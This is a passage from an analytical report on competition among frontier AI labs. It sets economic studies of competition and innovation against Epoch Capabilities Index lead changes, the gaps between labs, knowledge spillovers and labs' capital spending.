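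Competitors can react only to what they know about each other. On Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, entrants can submit many attempts before the deadline, and a public leaderboard shows their standing. Lemus and Marshall (2021) note in *Dynamic Tournament Design* that seeing the standings could discourage some entrants and make others work harder to stay competitive. They compared contests with and without a leaderboard, both in a model estimated from real contests and in competitions among students. In a 2018 version of the paper, based on 55 Kaggle contests, the information entrants received affected the outcome more than how the sponsor divided the prize or limited entry. Public rankings of AI models might therefore affect how hard labs compete.

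Sponsors of Kaggle contests usually award the whole prize according to the final ranking. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) propose prizes that depend on how a contest unfolds, to keep entrants motivated throughout. Sales of current models may already keep AI labs motivated in this way.

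## Company data on competition and the technology gap

Company data reflect real investments made over many years, but researchers usually have to infer companies' effort from patents and the toughness of competition from profits. The best-known study of this kind is the 2005 paper by Aghion and colleagues that introduced the simple step-by-step model and its inverted U. They collected data on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994, sorted them into 17 broad industries, such as chemicals and motor vehicles, and calculated average competition and innovation for each industry and year. This gave them 354 observations.

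Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by the number of US patents per company, giving more weight to patents that later patents cite. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin, where the margin is operating profit minus the cost of capital, divided by sales. A value of 0.95 means that companies keep 5p of every pound of sales. The measure ranges from 0.87, for makers of office and computing machinery in 1973, to 0.99, for car makers in 1982. The researchers preferred margins to market shares because many of the companies competed internationally, so shares of the British market would have been a poor measure of the competition they faced.

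### The inverted U in British industry

The fitted curve allows for lasting differences between industries and for events that affected every industry in the same year. Innovation peaks at a margin of about 5.3%, close to the median. The published coefficients imply the following pattern.

| Average profit margin | Competition measure | Patents, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.87 | 30% |
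| 10% | 0.90 | 64% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 100% |
| 3% | 0.97 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 69% |

Patenting differs greatly between the peak and the extremes of the curve, but most of the observations lie near the peak, where the curve is fairly flat. An industry one standard deviation from the average in either direction would produce only about 10% fewer patents than one at the peak.

Because innovation can also affect competition, Aghion and colleagues looked at policy changes that made some industries more competitive than others at particular times. The Thatcher government privatized companies in steel, telecoms and other industries. The competition authority intervened in brewing in 1986 and in razor blades in 1990. From 1988, the European single market removed trade barriers, which had been much higher in some industries than in others. These decisions had little obvious connection to how inventive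 an industry was, so a change in patenting that followed them is more likely to have resulted from competition.

The curve hardly changed when Aghion and colleagues made this adjustment. But they also used figures on trade, productivity and margins in the same industries in the US and France to predict British competition. A technological advance abroad could raise British patenting without any change in competition. In *Innovation & Competition in a Memory Process*, Correa (2011) tested the full set of predictors and concluded that they were not independent of innovation.

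The evidence is weaker for research spending, which is a closer match to effort in race models. Aghion and colleagues found a curve of the same shape, but it wasn't statistically significant. British companies didn't have to report research spending before 1990, so the sample was much smaller.

The falling half of the curve is also in some doubt. In *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), Gelman objected that the plotted data seem to rise and then level off, whereas the original analysis had fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere. In *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”* (2025), he tried a curve that could level off and still found a probability of over 99% that innovation rises and then falls. However, this result depends on the curve having the same shape in every industry, an assumption that would be hard to avoid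 with about 20 observations per industry.

### Whether close rivals respond more

An inverted U alone is weak evidence for step-by-step innovation, because other theories could also produce one. The model makes two further predictions: tougher competition widens the technology gap between firms, and the curve is steeper in industries where firms have similar levels of technology. The second prediction matters most for AI because it concerns how rivals behave when they are nearly level.

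To test both, Aghion and colleagues measured the technology gap by comparing each company's productivity with that of the most productive company in its industry. Productivity here is roughly a company's output for a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs. If the best company scores 100 and two others score 80 and 40, those two fall short by 20% and 60%. The industry's technology gap is the average shortfall.

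Gaps tended to be wider in more competitive industries. After allowing for lasting differences between industries, a rise of one standard deviation in competition was associated with a gap about 2 percentage points wider. The average gap was 49%, so this effect is small, and some of it may come from the way productivity is measured. Researchers seldom know what each company charges, so a company with high prices can look more productive than it is (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*).

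To test the second prediction, Aghion and colleagues compared all industries with those whose technology gaps were below the median. They report that the industries with smaller gaps innovated more at every level of competition and had a steeper curve. The two terms in their equation that let the curve vary with the gap are statistically significant together (p = 0.02), but neither is significant on its own.

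The published coefficients give this prediction less support than the paper's account suggests. If the gap enters the equation as a percentage shortfall, as the results table describes it, the results run slightly against the prediction, because industries with wider gaps innovate more. The signs make more sense if the equation only marks which industries have below-median gaps, as a later replication did. These close industries then produce 18% more patents than the others at a typical level of competition. From the least competitive observation to the peak, the absolute increase in patents is about 9% larger in close industries, but the percentage increase is smaller because they start from a higher level. Patenting in close industries also peaks at a slightly lower level of competition than in the others, whereas the model predicts a higher one.

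The median gap was 51%, so an industry could count as neck-and-neck even if its average company was only half as productive as the best one. Many companies in a category as broad as chemicals also don't compete with each other. The test shows at most that industries with somewhat smaller gaps respond somewhat differently to competition. Their situation is very different from that of two AI labs whose best models are too close to rank.

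### Why later studies disagree

Later research has found almost every possible relationship, even in the same country or the same data.

| Study | Companies | Relationship between competition and innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | British, 1973–1994 | Inverted U |
| Correa (2012) | The same | Positive until 1982, none afterwards |
| Hashmi's 2011 draft | American, 1976–2001 | Positive |
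| Hashmi (2013) | American | Mildly negative |
| Correa and Ornaghi (2014) | American, more than two decades | Positive |

Hashmi's *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013) covers manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. It measures innovation by patents weighted by citations, and uses changes in exchange rates to isolate the effect of competition. A stronger dollar makes imports cheaper, which increases competition for American companies for reasons unrelated to their own inventions.

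To explain why the US and UK results differ, Hashmi let the leader in the step-by-step model get more than one step ahead. The relationship between competition and innovation can then be negative or an inverted U, depending on how close firms are technologically. If British industries are more neck-and-neck than American ones, the escape-competition effect matters more in Britain. Hashmi found support for this, but acknowledged that differences in the data and samples could also explain the results.

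The draft from two years earlier makes the explanation less convincing. That version used other measures of foreign competition and found a positive American relationship, which Hashmi explained by assuming that American industries were the more neck-and-neck ones. The average technology gap was 49% in both countries. Because the theory can explain either result by reversing an assumption, neither result gives it much support.

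The American industries in the draft were also much less competitive than the British ones, with an average margin of 24% compared with 5%. An American industry one standard deviation more competitive than average would only just reach the bottom of the British range. If the margins are comparable and the British curve holds in the US, most American industries should be on its rising half. That would fit the draft's positive result better than the published negative one.

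Correa and Ornaghi found faster technological progress in more competitive American manufacturing markets, whether they measured progress by patents or by productivity growth. Hashmi's study also covers American manufacturing, so the number of neck-and-neck industries can't easily explain why the two studies disagree. Choices about method and measurement therefore seem to matter at least as much as the technology gap between firms.

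One of those choices is to treat patents from different years as equivalent. *Innovation and competition* (Correa, 2012) reanalysed the British data and found a break in the early 1980s. In 1982 the US created a special court for patent appeals, and critics argue that it made weak patents easier to obtain and defend. A later rise in patenting might therefore reflect legal tactics rather than invention. But splitting the data at the break leaves few observations on each side. In Correa's 2010 version of the analysis, the break appeared only in five industries where past patents helped to predict later ones, with 49 observations before 1983 and 55 after. The lack of a significant relationship in such a small sample doesn't show that none exists.

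Those five industries suggest another reason for the mixed results. In Correa's model, a firm that has just succeeded is more likely to succeed again, so catching up with the leader is worthwhile even under tough competition. Firms in the model are level most of the time, and tougher competition raises innovation. Using data on 220 American industries from 1991 to 2003, described in the 2011 thesis, Correa found this positive relationship in industries where past success mattered. In the others, more competition reduced innovation once competition was already tough.

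Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen reviewed the evidence on the inverted U and judged that it had held up "reasonably well". They added that, on average, studies find more positive relationships between competition and innovation than negative ones. The escape-competition effect therefore has better support than the claim that very tough competition slows innovation in an industry.

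### Disk-drive makers behind the leader

All these studies examine how innovation varies with competition, but none compares a leader's effort with a follower's. That comparison is needed to distinguish increasing dominance from action–reaction. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) compares the two among manufacturers of computer disk drives. The industry suits this comparison because the companies competed on something measurable, the amount of data a disk could store in a given space.

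Lerner found that companies behind the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's model predicts. The pattern remained after he controlled for technological opportunities, limits on financing, and companies entering and leaving the industry. It was weaker among companies that made disk drives for their own computers and when there were many entrants. Rivalry probably matters less in those cases, so the difference suggests that followers were responding to their position in the race.

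One participant in *Is AI like disk drives*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, thought the same could happen among AI companies separated by small gaps, but expected a company far behind to give up.

Research by the economist Igami on the disk-drive industry between 1981 and 1998 supports Reinganum's explanation that established companies hold back to protect their sales. Established drive makers could develop new drives more cheaply than entrants, and had a strong motive to do so first. But they were slower to introduce new drives, which would take sales from their old ones. The research compares established companies with entrants, though, and an established company isn't always the technological leader.

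Lerner's result comes closest in the company data to direct evidence of action–reaction, but it is about how often companies innovated rather than how much they spent. Followers may have innovated more often for the same money because they could imitate the leader.

### Patents and margins in an industry of a few labs

AI labs seldom patent their main advances, so a patent count would miss most of their work. Researchers could still compare one year with the next if labs always patented the same share of their advances. But a lab might start to patent heavily to protect itself from lawsuits, and its count would jump without any change in the pace of research. The same problem may affect the British data after 1982.

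Benchmark scores measure a lab's technological position more directly than patents or productivity calculated from sales do. Spending on computing power and staff is a better measure of effort. Griffith and Van Reenen note that research spending has the advantage of being in dollars, but that it is an input and doesn't show how much a company achieved.

Profit margins are even harder to interpret for labs that lose money. Suppose a lab has sales of $20 billion and loses $5 billion because it is training its next model. Even before subtracting the cost of capital, its competition measure would be 1.25, above the value of 1 that represents perfect competition. The British curve would predict practically no patents for an industry with that score, even though the lab is losing money because it invests heavily.

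A lab's margin on running its current models would be a better indicator of competition. If the margin fell soon after a rival cut prices, tougher competition would probably be the cause. But it could also fall because the lab's newest models cost more to run, so separate data on prices and running costs would help.

Better measures wouldn't show whether close competition causes labs to spend more. Aghion and colleagues could compare industries that policy changes affected at different times, and remove the effects of whatever was happening to all of them. Frontier AI is a single industry with a handful of companies, and new chips and investors' enthusiasm reach most of them at about the same time. If spending rises while the labs are level, researchers have no comparable industry with a wide technology gap from which to estimate how much it would have risen anyway.

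## Which lab has led, and for how long

Almost no single benchmark is useful for both 2023 and 2026 models, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts them on one scale, so it is well suited to tracking which AI lab has led over time.

Epoch AI does this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results on each benchmark. In the standard form of such a curve, a model of capability C should score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

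where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates the values for all models and benchmarks together. Suppose a is 0.3. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, models rated 160 and 162 would score 95% and 97%. On one with a difficulty of 165, they would score 18% and 29%, so the harder benchmark is much better at ranking them.

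Epoch AI set its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. It leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

By Epoch AI's count in July 2026, GPT-4 held first place for 352 days. The next longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for its o1-mini and 84 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 17 models that had led since GPT-4 stayed in first place for a median of about seven weeks.

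### Seventeen lead changes, nine between labs

Those figures are for models rather than labs. A table that Epoch AI built from its scores on 1 September 2026 allows a recount by lab. The table lists record-setting models in two series, reasoning and non-reasoning. Merging the series and keeping only models that beat every earlier model removes five non-reasoning models released after o1-mini, leaving GPT-4 and 17 successors.

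Eight of the 17 replaced a model from the same lab. The other nine moved first place from one lab to another.

| Date | New leader | Points behind before the release | Points ahead after it | Days the lab stayed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus) | 5.1 | 0.3 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 2.3 | 1.2 | 84 |
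| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI (o1-mini) | 1.0 | 6.6 | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6.5 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI (o3) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | 4.5 | 2.8 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) | 4.0 | 0.8 | 86 |

OpenAI led for 668 (80%) of the 831 days between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, Anthropic for 124 (15%) and Google for 39 (5%). OpenAI's leads lasted 167 days on average, compared with 41 days for its rivals' leads. OpenAI set several of its records with "Pro" versions, which cost more to run, but excluding those versions doesn't change which lab was first at the end of any day.

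The last row of the table is the least certain. In June, ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 in the July data, and by September Fable 5 led again by 0.8. Epoch AI re-estimates every score as it adds benchmarks and models, which is enough to reorder two models this close. The September table gives a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

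The July and September data both contain 17 leaders after GPT-4, but Fable 5 is a leader only in the September data, so one of the July leaders must have dropped out. It was probably Claude Opus 4.6. In the July scores, Opus 4.6 beat every earlier model when it came out on 5 February 2026, the same day OpenAI released the slightly better GPT-5.3 Codex. In the September scores, it fell 0.1 short of the record.

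Most of the other changes are also within the margin of error. Only two of the 17 record-setters have a range entirely above their predecessor's: o1-mini, which passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1, which passed o1-mini. This is a strict test, because two models can differ even if their ranges overlap. Only the first of these was a lead change between labs, and it came with a new kind of model.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*). Astra scored 166 on the ECI and Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). If the count runs to 3 September, OpenAI's share of days in first place falls to 73% and Anthropic's rises to 23%.

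The order since then is harder to establish. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the top two models on the ECI, so Fable 5.2 must have passed GPT-6 Astra. If nothing else led in between, first place has changed about 20 times between models and 11 times between labs since February 2024. If GPT-6.2 Astra then passed Fable 5.2, each count rises by one. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

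### Chance, or a strong leader with interruptions

The lab setting the record changed nine times over 17 records, about what we would expect from either two equally matched labs or one dominant lab with occasional interruptions. If chance decided each record, two equally matched labs would average about 8.5 changes and three about 11.3. OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records, Anthropic three and Google two, and shuffling these into a random order gives an average of 8.1 changes.

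The split between labs is more informative than the number of changes. If the three labs had been equally likely to set each record, the chance of any one of them setting 12 or more would have been about 0.6%. That calculation assumes the records are independent, which isn't quite true, because o3-pro was a stronger version of o3 and GPT-5 Pro of GPT-5. Even so, the three labs don't look like equals in the period up to June 2026. One lab seems to have usually been ahead, by a margin small enough for others to pass it now and then.

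Every time a rival took first place before June 2026, the next record came from OpenAI. This is only weak evidence of action–reaction, in which OpenAI worked harder whenever it fell behind, because OpenAI set most of the records anyway. If the order of the records were shuffled at random, no two of the five records by other labs would be consecutive about one time in five. The pattern has probably ended too, because Anthropic seems to have followed Fable 5 with another record, Fable 5.1.

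Giovannetti's model, in which rivals swap the lead every period, fits AI labs poorly. Leads have lasted from 16 to 216 days and spanned one to four consecutive records.

### Whether labs draw level before they pass

In the step-by-step models, a follower must catch up with the leader before it can overtake. In the public record, labs usually skip that stage. In seven of the nine changes of leader, the lab that took first place had trailed by two points or more until the day of the release. In the other two, OpenAI was within a point of Anthropic when it released GPT-4 Turbo and o1-mini.

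But a lab may catch up before it releases the model that shows this. Google's best score was 145.8 in June 2025 and 153.1 in November, when it went from 4.5 points behind OpenAI to 2.8 ahead. That is 7.2 points in 166 days, or 16 points a year, only a little faster than the frontier as a whole. If Google improved steadily over that time, it passed OpenAI's best public score in about mid-September, two months before anyone outside Google could see it.

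When releases are staggered, even a lab that is always behind can take first place. Suppose two labs both improve by 14 points a year, and one is always a point behind the other. Each releases a model every 12 weeks, and their releases are six weeks apart. A lab gains 1.6 points in six weeks, so the weaker lab's new model beats the stronger lab's current one by 0.6 points. The weaker lab then holds first place until the stronger lab's next release six weeks later, so it leads for half of every year.

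Google's move in March 2025 looks more like a real leap. Its best model in January was 6.5 points behind o1, and the one it released ten weeks later was 2.0 points ahead. That gain of 8.4 points would usually take the frontier about seven months. The January model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model, so some of the gain probably came from applying the same techniques to a large one.

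We can't tell from the record whether AI labs leapfrog in the economists' sense, because it shows only the labs' positions at each release. But it is evidence against slow catch-up, in which a follower closes the gap one small step at a time and everyone can see it coming.

### What release dates reveal about effort

Labs disclose their spending irregularly, but their releases are public. The next table shows, for each year, the number of days between 1 January and 13 August on which each lab released at least one model listed in Epoch AI's September table.

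| Lab | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 7 |
| xAI | 3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 3 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together made 19 releases in each of the two years, even though the top two labs were much closer together in 2026. The release counts therefore give no evidence that effort peaks when labs are level.

Counting releases reveals little about a lab's progress, as Anthropic and Alibaba show. In mid-August 2025, both were five to six points behind GPT-5, and both released models far more often over the next year. Anthropic took the lead, while Alibaba was still six points behind. A release may be a new model that took months to train or a minor update to an old one, and a lab preparing a large release may put out nothing for a while.

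Two rough comparisons of release dates give no good evidence that losing first place made OpenAI work faster. OpenAI retook the lead after 40, 84, 16, 23 and 86 days, a median of 40, while the median time between its records when it was leading was eight weeks. The first figure is counted from the rival's release, by which time OpenAI's next model may have been nearly finished. Counted from OpenAI's own previous record, the same five waits lasted between 65 and 392 days, all longer than eight weeks. This second comparison is biased towards long waits, because a rival is more likely to overtake OpenAI during a long wait than a short one.

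The frontier's steady pace is a little more informative. The closest lab was 7.5 points behind the leader at the end of 2024 and less than one point behind by August 2026, yet a straight line of 14 points a year fits the whole period well. If labs had greatly increased their effort as the gap closed, the frontier should have risen faster, unless progress was becoming harder at about the same rate.

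### How wide the gaps are

The table shows how far each lab's best public model was behind the leader's, using the September scores.

| Lab | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 5.1 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Google | 9.3 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| xAI | No score | 11.9 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 12.6 | 13.7 | 22.0 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek | 30.6 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

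By August 2026, all six labs were within 7.3 points of each other, or about six months of progress at the average pace. Under increasing dominance, the leader would have pulled further ahead. Google is the only lab in the table that lost much ground in 2026. Its position has probably improved since, because Kan and colleagues call its later Gemini 4 Neon overrated but an impressive improvement.

Another measure of a lab's advantage is how long it takes for another lab to match its record score. For the 17 records from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, the median was 86 days, with a range from 16 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 216 for o3. That median is nearly twice the seven weeks that a typical model spends in first place, because labs often replace their own leading model before a rival matches it.

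Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further back. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the lag at four months on average since January 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 analysis. In points, Epoch AI found an average gap of eight, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. (At the average pace, eight points would take seven months, but the frontier moved faster than usual in early 2026. An open model also falls further behind every week until its successor arrives.)

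Individual releases vary a lot around that average. When the Chinese lab Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the model was 10.5 points behind Claude Fable 5. Google had passed GLM-5.2's score seven months earlier.

The lag also depends on the task. On a cybersecurity version of the index, the best open-weight model in October matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee* page. The general index may understate the gap, because there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

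### Why the gaps stay small

A three-month lead is short in an industry where training one model can take months. Several kinds of knowledge spread quickly between labs, and each leaves some evidence in the record.

Reasoning models are the best example of an idea spreading. OpenAI released the first two in September 2024 and kept their raw reasoning hidden, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Within five and a half months, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released their own. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 3 points higher than OpenAI's o1-mini had four months earlier. Rivals apparently didn't need the full method, because knowing that the approach worked, and roughly how, helped them decide where to put their effort.

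DeepSeek then published R1's weights and a description of how it had trained the model. Alibaba matched R1's score to within a tenth of a point 14 weeks later. Alibaba may have been on course to do so anyway, but it didn't have to rediscover the method because DeepSeek had published it.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can transfer ability even to a lab that doesn't know how the stronger model was trained. DeepSeek tested this with a mid-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Trained on examples written by DeepSeek's own R1, the model solved 73% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. It solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that distillation is powerful, but not how much labs gain by using it on each other, because a rival would have to work from whatever R1 outputs it could buy or collect.

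People also carry knowledge from lab to lab. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Meta, whose Llama 4 models had disappointed, set up a new laboratory in mid-2025 and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. Just before Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, its best public model was 25.5 points behind the leader. Muse Spark cut the gap to 6.0 points, closing three-quarters of it in one release. This resembles the models of economic growth in which a single success brings a follower level with the leader, or nearly so. The new staff don't explain all of the improvement, because Meta was also buying enormous amounts of computing power.

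Matching a level that another lab has already reached takes less and less computation. The July data include estimates of the number of calculations used to train some of the models.

| Earlier model | Later model | Difference in score | Time between releases | Reduction in training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | +3.1 | 5 months | 7 times |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.3 | 8½ months | 7 times |
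| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | +1.3 | 6½ months | 86 times |

Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, so the last two ratios could be far off. The later models are all open-weight models from Chinese labs, which may have tuned them to the benchmarks. Some of the saving may also come from distillation, since a lab that trains on a rival's outputs benefits from the rival's computation without repeating it.

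This overlap makes it hard to estimate the imitation rate in the step-by-step models, which separate copying from a follower's own research. The scores show only how long the two take together, about three months.

### Models that outsiders haven't seen

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so the company's first long lead probably began well before the public record shows.

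The number of lead changes depends on whether o3 is counted from its announcement on 20 December 2024 or its release on 16 April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place 16 days before the release. OpenAI may already have had a better model by then, though the released o3 was not identical to the one announced in December. If o3 counts from its announcement, Google's first lead disappears and the lead changes labs seven times instead of nine. OpenAI would then have led without a break for 432 days, from September 2024 to November 2025, which is longer than the year for which GPT-4 led.

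In a more recent example, from April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI noted that partner organizations had been using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. In the September table, however, Anthropic's best model at the start of May was nearly six points behind OpenAI's. Anyone who used that gap to predict how hard Anthropic would try might have been wrong about which lab was ahead.

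The labs themselves have only partial information about who leads. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the research group, Anthropic runs its own version of the index, using hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic can score its own unreleased models this way, but not those of OpenAI or Google. Two labs may therefore both believe they are ahead, or both fear they are behind, and choose their effort accordingly.

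## How trailing labs have spent

If the discouragement effect holds, a lab that has fallen well behind should cut its spending, or at least increase it more slowly than the leader does. Labs rarely disclose what they spend on a new model, so for most of them the closest official figure is the parent company's capital spending, which covers chips, data centres and other equipment. That figure also includes a lot of spending unrelated to the race, so it can rise even if the lab is not putting more effort into competing.

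### Meta and Google

During 2025, Meta fell from 13.7 to 22 points behind the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In June, two months after releasing Llama 4, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its new AI lab. It reportedly offered some researchers at rival labs more than $100 million to join.

Meta's capital spending rose too, from $72 billion in 2025 to an expected $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and the cash left over after such spending fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Meta (2026) also reported a 68% rise in total costs, but without a legal settlement the rise was about 36%.

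Meta had planned most of the 2025 increase before Llama 4 came out. In January 2025 it expected to spend $60–65 billion that year, and in late April it raised the range only to $64–72 billion. The 2026 budget is better evidence, because Meta set it when it knew how far behind it was.

The money seems to have bought results. After Muse Spark closed most of the gap in April 2026, Meta released three more versions within five months. The last came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). In October Meta launched Muse Wonder, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called its first frontier model. The stronger version scored 56 on the same index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Chen (2026), in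 *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. (The September and October scores don't seem to be on the same scale.)

Google's first response to falling behind hardly shows in its capital spending. Within weeks of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and in April 2023 the company merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Yet its parent company, Alphabet, raised capital spending by only 2% in 2023. A company can put more effort into catching up without increasing its budget by moving researchers from other projects.

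The large increases came later, and at about the same time as Meta's.

| Year | Google's gap at year end | Alphabet's capital spending | Meta's gap at year end | Meta's capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.3 points | $32 billion | 12.6 points | $28 billion |
| 2024 | 7.5 points | $53 billion | 13.7 points | $39 billion |
| 2025 | 2.0 points | $91 billion | 22.0 points | $72 billion |

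Over these two years Google's gap shrank by 7.3 points and Meta's grew by 9.4, but Alphabet's capital spending rose by a factor of 2.8 and Meta's by 2.6. If a lab's position strongly affected its parent's spending, those two factors should have differed much more.

Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global whom Gerut cites, expects spending on technology infrastructure to reach $790 billion in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025. Analysts expect Meta to spend about $140 billion of that, which would leave its share unchanged from 2025, at 18%.

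So Meta's spending has kept up with the industry's boom. That counts against the strongest versions of the discouragement effect, such as Vickers's tug-of-war, where a follower a few steps behind makes little effort. But it isn't evidence of action–reaction, which would have raised Meta's share of the spending.

### Spending that serves rivals

xAI nearly halved its gap between the end of 2024 and August 2026, to 6.3 points. SpaceX, which Elon Musk also runs, took it over in February 2026. In the third quarter SpaceX's capital spending was $19.6 billion, including rockets and satellites, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Analysts expect about $70 billion for the whole year and $197 billion in the 2028 fiscal year. This doesn't look like a company that is giving up.

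SpaceX's capital spending overstates xAI's own effort, because some of the equipment it bought is used by Anthropic and Google, which are ahead of xAI. SpaceX leases computing power to both labs, and those leases account for part of its AI revenue, which nearly tripled in one quarter to $7.56 billion.

Amazon shows even more clearly that a company's capital spending reveals little about its place in the AI race. In February 2026 it said it would spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, mostly for its cloud business. By late July it had stopped developing most of its own Nova models, including the high-end Premier and Omni. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) calls this a retreat from a race Amazon never led. Amazon had also laid off some staff working on general-purpose AI and closed its AGI Lab, which was less than two years old.

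It didn't stop altogether, though. Amazon moved engineers and computing power to a single team under the researcher Pieter Abbeel, with orders to build one frontier model. Similarly, in Liu's race model, a follower takes a gamble before it drops out. Putting everything into one model is presumably riskier than developing several, but offers a better chance of catching up.

The result, Ergo, came out on 1 December. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 65.4 on a set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of the training data. That is below the current leaders' models, Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3) and GPT-6 Astra (80.8), but above the previous generation, which the same two labs were selling earlier in the year (40.8 and 55.3). Amazon chose the tasks, so the comparison may favor Ergo.

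### OpenAI's response to Anthropic

OpenAI's position in 2026 depends on what we measure. On the Epoch index it led until June, and in late November Parekh had it tied with Anthropic. In sales to businesses, and especially in coding tools, it was clearly behind. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. (Pejic's two horses are Anthropic and Google. Parekh's, eight days earlier, were Anthropic and OpenAI.)

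OpenAI responded largely by changing direction. 凤凰网's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the company had spread its computing power over projects such as the video app Sora while developers were switching to Anthropic's Claude Code. In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a model aimed at coding and other professional work, after managers overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. When OpenAI learned that Anthropic was negotiating with Cerebras, whose chips run coding tasks quickly, it hurried to sign a deal first.

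Later OpenAI put its president, Greg Brockman, in charge of overhauling its products, hired its first chief revenue officer and offered business customers discounts. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was popular enough with developers that Anthropic widened access to its Fable model to compete. Both firms tried harder as the follower caught up, as Harris and Vickers's tug-of-war model predicts.

OpenAI's research results also improved. The company measures how well its underlying models predict text, and by Parekh's reading of its chart, the results changed little from late 2023 to 2025. In 2026 they improved about five times as much as they had over the previous three years. Greater effort could explain this, but so could new ideas or data centres that OpenAI ordered long before it fell behind.

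Under action–reaction, the follower should outspend the leader. It's hard to say whether OpenAI, now the follower, outspends Anthropic. Pejic puts OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter at 24 times Anthropic's, although the companies' accounting differs. OpenAI was also losing heavily well before Anthropic overtook it, so its losses may not be a reaction to falling behind. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

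### Labs that gave up

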